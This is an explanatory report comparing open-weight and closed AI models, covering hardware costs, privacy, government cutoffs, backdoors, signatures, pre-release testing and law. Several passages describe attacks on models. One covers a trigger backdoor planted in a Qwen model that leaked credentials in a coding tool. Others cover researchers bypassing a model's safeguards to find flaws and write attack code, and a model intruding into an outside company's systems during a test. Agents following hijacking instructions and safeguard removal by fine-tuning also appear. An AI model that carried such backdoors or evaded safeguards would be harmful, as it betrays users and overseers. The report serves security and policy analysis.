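| Model | Weights | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 terabytes | 1.4 terabytes |
| EXAONE 4.0, from the Korean company LG | 32 billion | 64 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |

K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, slightly larger than the 4-bit estimate because Moonshot stored some parts at 16 bits. Nearly all of K3's layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them, so the model uses only about 104 billion weights per token. The whole file still has to be in memory because the next token may need a different 16 experts (AMD, 2026).

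The chipmaker AMD ran K3 on one server with eight of its MI355X graphics processors. It estimates that the weights and a conversation of a million tokens would take up about 205 of the 288 gigabytes on each chip. Stored at 16 bits each, the weights alone would fill about 20 of these chips. AMD made no claims about speed. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a set-up with 16 Nvidia processors in two servers. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, probably because serving many customers at once takes far more capacity than a demonstration.

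With its weights stored at 4 bits each, EXAONE fits on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost less than $2,500 in August 2025. That month, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on one such card matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE, for example, scored 74% on the GPQA science questions in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

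Pan and colleagues priced the hardware for Kimi K2, a smaller model than K3, at $240,000. Governments, large companies, hosting firms and a few well-funded laboratories can afford to run K3 themselves, but most small businesses, schools and individuals can't. They can run a smaller model on their own machines or use K3 as a service from a host they choose.

### What users gain from having the weights

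People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to anyone. ITPro's *TrendAI targets open weight model gains with Nvidia Nemotron deal* describes a security company that now installs Nvidia's open Nemotron models inside its customers' systems. The company is mainly targeting public bodies and regulated firms, many of which are expected to process data locally. This is a sales announcement, so it is better evidence of demand than of improved privacy.

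Keeping a closed provider's servers in the customer's own country may not keep the data private. Entrepreneur points out that American law can require a provider to disclose data even when it is stored abroad. To avoid this, a European hospital could run an open model itself or hire a European host to run it, though the host would then see the data.

The privacy of an open model also depends on how people use it. South Korea temporarily removed DeepSeek's chatbot from app stores over allegations that the company had sent user data to China without consent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The allegations were about the app, and someone who ran DeepSeek's weights on a disconnected computer would not send the company any data.

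Users can also adapt an open model to their own language or work. Eiras and colleagues cite Latxa and LeoLM, whose developers took Meta's Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, and continued training it on Basque and German text, respectively. They did not have to pay for the original training, which is by far the largest cost.

Finally, a downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to JLW Newsletter's *AI Models • Open Source vs Frontier* (2026). A company that has tested a model on hundreds of its own documents may have to repeat the tests when the provider replaces that model. With an open model, the company chooses when to switch, but it keeps the old model's faults and outdated knowledge until it does.

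### When a government cuts off access

On June 12, 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

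The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models during that time, though these were weaker.

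Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, but on July 1 Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and some Indian government agencies and companies had recently gained access to Mythos, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). These agencies and companies had no say in an American decision about tools they used to protect their own systems. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the rival developer Cohere, called the US order "a massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

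Governments can restrict open models too. In July, the White House was considering limiting access to Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI*. A ban could force American hosts to drop K3, and most of K3's users depend on a host. Open models therefore give the most protection against being cut off to organisations that own enough hardware to run them, and to people who can make do with a small model.

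A compromise may suit customers who care more about privacy than about continued access. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published a draft standard for running a closed model on a customer's own hardware with the weights encrypted. Each time the model starts, the machine has to prove what hardware and software it uses, and a separate server releases the decryption key only if these meet conditions the developer has approved. The customer's data can stay in house, but the developer can withdraw access later, and a government could presumably order it to.

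The standard is at an early stage. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the standard's public tests use synthetic evidence and skip the check on the graphics processor. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware. Even on real hardware, the system can't distinguish an authorised key from one an attacker has extracted from a chip.

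### What closed services do better

Most people want a chatbot that works without setup. Eiras and colleagues, who favour open release, concede that few open models had a widely used interface for non-technical people, and that closed products can be easier to use and offer better legal protection. A business that runs its own model also has to pay for staff, management time and often extra security. Large corporations can bear these costs more easily than small firms.

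Closed services also reach many people. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions. Eiras and colleagues cite evidence that people on lower incomes mostly choose free versions of such services. A $2,500 graphics card would cost someone who earns $1,000 a year two and a half years' income, but they could use a free chatbot on a phone they may already own.

Developers of open models offer chatbots too, as DeepSeek does, so the convenience of a chatbot doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. But people who use DeepSeek's app depend on DeepSeek much as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI. They benefit from the published weights only indirectly. For example, another company could offer the same model if DeepSeek withdrew it.

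### Could open models reduce global inequality?

Eiras and colleagues argue that workers in poorer countries, for example in call centres and software development, may lose their jobs to AI. New jobs could make up for this, but perhaps not if AI is too expensive for local companies or badly suited to their needs. Eiras and colleagues think closed models are often too expensive, and also lack good support for local languages, relevant cultural content and effective safety measures. Communities could adapt open models themselves if they get the necessary training and support.

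Generative AI services often cost more to use in languages other than English, because they charge by the token and the software that divides text into tokens usually works best for English. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, a speaker of that language pays three times as much for the same request. Open models usually divide other languages into more tokens too, but a local team with the weights can change how the model divides text and train it further, while customers of a closed service have to wait for the provider to do so.

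Latxa, a Basque model, and LeoLM, a German one, show that small teams can adapt an open model to their language. But Basque and German speakers mostly live in rich countries with well-equipped universities, so these projects are weak evidence about what would happen in a country with few AI engineers and little computing power, where the condition about training and support matters most.

Open-weight models broaden access to powerful tools, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on their risks and regulation. But wider access does not by itself raise anyone's income. The people who benefit may be those who already have good education and internet access. If so, open models could reduce inequality between countries but increase it within them.

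The argument about cost has probably weakened, because prices have fallen for both closed and open models, and free services cover many simple needs. Open models still have an advantage for companies that process large amounts of text, since they can rent a cheap model from a host without buying hardware. The argument about adaptation holds up better. It applies mainly to small models, which a university or start-up can afford to retrain, and which can also run where the internet connection is poor.

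The claim is plausible but unproven. A study could test it by giving some firms in a low-income country an open model adapted to the local language, giving similar firms a closed service at the same price, and comparing their output and hiring after a year or two.

### Backdoors

A local team that builds on a downloaded model has to trust everyone who has handled the file. Any of them may have planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery built one into a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. It then ran the model in Codex CLI, an OpenAI tool that lets a model work on a programmer's files. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

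Another team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, attacked a component that some newer models use as a memory for facts. In a controlled experiment, they planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Moonshot AI says K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. If an attacker chose one of them as the trigger, a tester who tried a billion at random would have about a one-in-four-million chance of finding it. Real attackers might prefer something their victims are sure to type, such as the name of a program. A tester has a better chance of guessing a trigger like that, but still can't rule out a backdoor by failing to find one.

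### What a signature proves

Digital signatures let users check whether a model file has been tampered with, even if they don't have the original to compare it with. The developer runs the file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Users calculate the fingerprint of the file they received and check it against the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has altered even one weight, the fingerprints will not match.

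A valid signature proves that the file is the one the developer published, but not that the developer is honest. The signature would be just as valid if an employee had planted a backdoor before release or poisoned training data had introduced one. The developer's signature also stops being useful once someone legitimately changes the model, because every fine-tuned or compressed version is a new file. Users of that version have to decide whether to trust whoever made it as well as the original developer.

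Loading a model file can also be dangerous. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run any program hidden in the file as soon as someone loads it. Attackers have used this to spread malicious software. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs warn that a file can be unsafe even after the site hosting it has scanned it. Safer formats can prevent this attack, but not backdoors, which are in the model's weights.

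### The guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. They argue that open and closed models share many risks, so openness alone does not determine how risky a system is. The main difference is that a company running an open model may have to provide its own safeguards and monitoring.

The guidance divides the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types. It advises companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". If a model has no signature, the company should record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance,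 so good benchmark scores don't show that the safeguards still work.

After installing a model, companies should watch for new variants, newly reported weaknesses and changes to the sites that distribute it. Attackers may exploit a weakness before a company can retrain the model, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend surrounding the model with controls that the company can change quickly, such as filters, limits on who can use it and how often, and human oversight.

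This advice is sensible for a bank with a security department. A ten-person firm is unlikely to follow much of it, and would probably be safer with a host or a closed service that handles security for its customers. The advice also suits Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both profit when companies run open models, because it leaves so much of the responsibility with the companies running them.

NVIDIA has since made some of the work easier. On December 1 it released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses and testing whether a repair has worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The firm Artificial Analysis has also adopted the list of risks for a public ranking of open and closed models. The ranking tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing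 everything. NVIDIA is also expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It already makes the chips that most open models run on, and it would then own the main site for downloading them.

### Chinese models, and services that change unseen

Another reason for distrust, according to F5 Labs, is that users can't tell without the training data whether someone has deliberately trained a model to favour certain answers. F5 raised this in a study of Chinese models, but added that American, French and other open models have security limitations too.

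In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives. The department promotes American technology abroad, so tests by a government with less at stake would be useful. Weaker safety training could explain the first result, and Chinese rules on political content could explain the second, so neither implies a backdoor. A company that finds such faults in an open model can try to train them out, but users of DeepSeek's app cannot change the model.

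With a closed service, the model that a user tests may not be the one that answers requests next month, or even the next request. Since Fable 5's return, requests blocked by Anthropic's filters have gone to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced this, but it can still affect results. When Moonshot, a competitor, ran Fable 5 on a set of long programming tasks in July, the service fell back to another model on 35% of them. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score.

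Customers can check a service for unannounced changes by asking it the same questions at regular intervals, but small changes are hard to detect. If a model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, a customer would need to ask almost 700 questions in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing. A company with a few hundred test questions could easily miss this 50% increase in errors.

Customers who use an open model through a host have the same problem, because they never see the file and so can't check its signature. He and colleagues found that the accuracy of the same Llama model varied widely between hosts. A host could use hardware checks like those in OPAQUE's standard to prove which file it is running. Until hosts offer such proof, only people who run the model themselves can be sure which version they are using.

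## Testing requirements and law

Users can check which model file they have, but most can't test it for dangerous abilities, so they depend on someone else testing it before release. Two texts from July 2026 set out the main positions on whether governments should intervene: the industry letter supporting open weights that Nvidia published, and Dario Amodei's reply for Anthropic three days later.

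### Where the letter and Anthropic agree

The letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", had 77 signatories, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. In the text that Nvidia published, the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would weaken competition or push innovation abroad.

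Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei instead asks the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

| Question | Signatories of the letter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
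| Ban open weights? | No | No |
| Benefits of open weights | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Agrees, though it sees stronger competition only "for some use cases" |
| Distillation | Protect ordinary use; target unlawful copying through legal and commercial measures | Accepts this remedy and wants the government to deter large-scale operations |
| Chip sales to China | No position | Stop them |
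| Mandatory tests before release | No position; they favour protections tied to demonstrated harm | Yes, for sufficiently capable models |

The main disagreement is about when a government should act. Waiting for demonstrated harm is riskier with an open model, because nobody can recall the copies. The signatories don't explain what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature.

Supporting open weights is compatible with supporting tests. Google signed the letter ten days after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

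Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would spare most small developers the cost of testing, but not Moonshot or Zhipu, whose models compete most directly with Anthropic's. The suspicion is therefore reasonable, although tests could be worthwhile even if they helped Anthropic.

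### How a capability threshold would work

Under a capability threshold, a developer has to test a model for specified dangerous abilities, and a high enough result triggers extra duties or stops the release. Amodei wants tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks, but the American government's current plan covers only hacking. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the threshold lies.

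Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That is long enough for automated hacking tests but too short for a trial like the 2025 laboratory study of novices, which took eight weeks after recruitment.

The order sets no penalty for a high score and explicitly rules out its use to create a licensing requirement. The government and the developer may instead choose trusted partners to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails his tests. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that reviews have no force unless models that fail are banned.

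The same test result can justify selling access to a model but not publishing its weights. The reason is easiest to see in a formula:

harm that gets through = harm without safeguards × (1 − share the safeguards stop)

A regulator that sets different thresholds for open and closed release has to test the closed service's safeguards too, because the closed threshold depends on how much harm they prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would add 40 million dollars of harm a year without safeguards, and that the government allows at most 10 million. If a closed service prevents 90% of the harm, 4 million remains, and the developer may sell access. The developer may not publish an open version if users can remove every safeguard, since all 40 million would remain. A closed model could therefore be ten times as dangerous before safeguards as an open one. If the safeguards prevented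 only half the harm, it could be only twice as dangerous, and this model would exceed the limit in either form.

Testers also have to prepare open and closed models differently. They can test a closed model as customers will use it, but before testing an open model they should make it as dangerous as they can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more in larger models. Testing an open model as published would therefore be most misleading for the largest models.

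Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it and base the decision on the results. This answers an objection that MacCarthy discusses, that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. It is a better reply than his, which is that people can also get around closed models' safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning.

### Releasing a model in stages

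A model that is too risky to publish immediately may still be safe enough to offer under supervision. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how an American developer of open models would widen access, roughly in this order:

1. Selected defenders use the model through a service, so that they can find and fix weaknesses early.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's machines to build tools that detect or block attacks.
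3. Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
4. The public uses it through a monitored service.
5. The developer publishes the weights if the evidence so far supports it.

The company does not treat publication as automatic, and a model could stay at any stage. Fine-tuning through a service gives customers much of the benefit of having the weights, because they can choose their own data and training methods. The provider can still monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would profit from customers at that stage.

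A supervised trial needs many users to reveal rare misuse. Suppose one user in 100,000 attempts something seriously harmful and monitoring catches half of these attempts. A trial with 20,000 users would have about a 10% chance of finding a case, while a trial with a million would almost certainly find one. A trial may also miss criminals who know when the weights will be released and wait until then.

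Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This comparison relies on the moving baseline discussed earlier, and the company acknowledges that matching existing models is not enough on its own. It has yet to publish what evidence it would require at each stage or when it would stop. Without these criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a supervised stage really tests the model or only delays its release.

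### European and state law

The EU's AI Act and two American state laws set duties for developers of the most capable models, but only the AI Act has separate rules for open models.

| Law | Which models | Treatment of open weights | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that pose systemic risk | Exempt from some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk | Documentation; at systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
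| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No separate rules | Published safety framework and model reports; most incidents reported within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No separate rules | Published safety framework; incidents reported within 72 hours |

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial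 agreement for some uses, so Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify.

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. At six operations per weight, training a model like K3 would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on. Reaching the threshold in the California and New York laws would take about 160 trillion tokens, so a leading open model could face the EU's strictest duties while falling outside both state laws.

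Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly modifies an open model can also become its provider under EU rules, and so take on legal duties. The guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, so people who remove safeguards will normally stay far below that threshold.

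SB 53 treats a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers downloads as well as services. The heaviest duties in both state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does not set a level of danger that bars a model's release, but a large developer can face penalties for breaking its own published framework.

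SB 53 also avoids the moving baseline in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general AI model such as Claude or Kimi). A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too.

### Federal testing and the exemption for open models

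On August 4, 2026, White House officials told leading AI companies that the voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* emphasised the benefit to Chinese developers, but the exemption covers open models in general, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

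Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House's AI review programme covers only closed American models with the "most advanced" hacking abilities, and that open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply. If "most advanced" means as capable as the best current models, open models would seldom qualify even without an exemption, because they usually trail by several months. They would eventually qualify if the threshold were a fixed level of ability.

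Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supports American open models and opposes regulation, which he says would be out of date within 48 hours. This is a fair objection to writing specific tests into law, but a legislature could require testing and let a technical body update the tests.

MacCarthy points out that the exemption lets a company avoid review by publishing a model. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had got into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor. The government's programme would not have covered that successor, even though users could have removed its safeguards.

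Six American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, accepted broader voluntary commitments on September 29; no Chinese developer has signed. Each company promised internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and aim for the committees to meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

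The government also has little capacity to run tests itself. Its testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A laboratory trial like the 2025 one with novices would cost almost a fifth of its annual budget. Mandatory tests would therefore require a much better-funded centre or approved outside testers.

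### What governments can enforce after release

Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. An order to withdraw a closed model could end all access to it in Europe, but recalling K3 would achieve little because Moonshot does not control the copies that others hold. Anyone with a copy could send K3's 1.56 terabytes abroad in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

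MacCarthy thinks a ban could still work, because most people download open models from sites like Hugging Face or use them through cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child abuse imagery, which governments enforce even though some people break them. Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using open models does nothing about misuse, since dangerous people are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But MacCarthy's ban would also apply to the hosts, which criminals who can't afford a server depend on.

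A ban on hosting would limit access to large models more than small ones. It would keep most individuals from using K3, because they can't afford the hardware to run it themselves, but it would not stop a foreign government or a well-funded gang. Small models run on a gaming card, so people can use them without a hosting service. If the best small models still trail closed models by 6 to 12 months, restricting a large model might delay wider access to its abilities by only a few months, though small models may take longer to match it on long hacking tasks.

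Hosts would also have trouble recognising banned models. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Researchers can sometimes trace a variant to its source by comparing weights or looking for hidden marks, but a determined person can defeat these methods. Casper and colleagues add that many people in different countries may have modified a model before it causes harm, making it hard to decide who is responsible.

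American officials considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. They also considered putting several Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist. Officials worried about stifling innovation stopped both proposals, according to PPC Land, which cites Axios. The hosting proposal might have amounted to a ban in practice, because no host can prove that a model has no backdoor.

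Chip suppliers are easier to regulate because chips are physical and few companies make the best ones. Amodei considers chip controls the most direct way to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States, and expects them to also make it harder to train models outside the reach of American law. The controls would do little about models that are already public, since criminals can run them on chips that suppliers have already sold. They would also hold back harmless Chinese models along with dangerous ones.

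### Whether China would cooperate

Most leading open models are Chinese, so mandatory testing would have a large gap without Beijing's cooperation. China has strong reasons to keep publishing its models, including influence abroad, a shortage of computing power, and outside help in improving them. On July 17, the day after Moonshot launched K3, President Xi Jinping called for China to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about AI's advance, according to The Wire China.

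China also has reason to set limits, since criminals could use a published hacking model against Chinese companies as easily as American ones. Its October proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure suggests that officials take this risk seriously. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and users of a downloaded model could ignore any prohibition.

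Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, which also threaten China. MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of selling any model there, to give China a reason to negotiate. That leverage may be weaker than it seems, because Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress they had never paid a Chinese developer for the models they use. A developer that earns nothing from such users would lose little revenue if they had to stop using its models, though it would lose influence and outside help with them.

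### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

American companies could also offer stronger open models of their own, and the Manhattan Institute proposes an incentive for them to do so. Leading developers want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would guarantee that they could cooperate on security without being prosecuted for collusion. To claim this protection, a company would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

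Legal protection for sharing security information has some value to AI companies. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let their researchers contact researchers at rival firms about security problems. A shared warning about a new distillation method or an agent's escape could help several companies. The Manhattan Institute wants the public to get something in return for allowing this sharing.

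The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away valuable trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible but admits that the range is narrow. The range may be even narrower than the institute expects. An American model clearly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming would probably also be better at hacking, because the two skills are hard to separate, and it could then be the most capable hacking tool that anyone can download.

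A company that wanted antitrust protection without publishing its model would benefit if the model failed its evaluations. It could deliberately build a model that was slightly too dangerous, or do little to reduce the danger. Regulators would need to remove the protection after repeated failures, but doing so would pressure evaluators to pass models in time for the next scheduled release.

*Position* (2025) more modestly proposes that governments require leading developers to publish, after a set delay, small models resembling their largest ones. This is meant to help safety researchers, assuming that findings from small models carry over to large ones. Small models would be safer to publish than models strong enough to compete with K3.1 Pro, and more researchers could afford to run them. But they would give businesses little reason to stop using the best Chinese models, and studies of them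 can miss failures that occur only in strong models.
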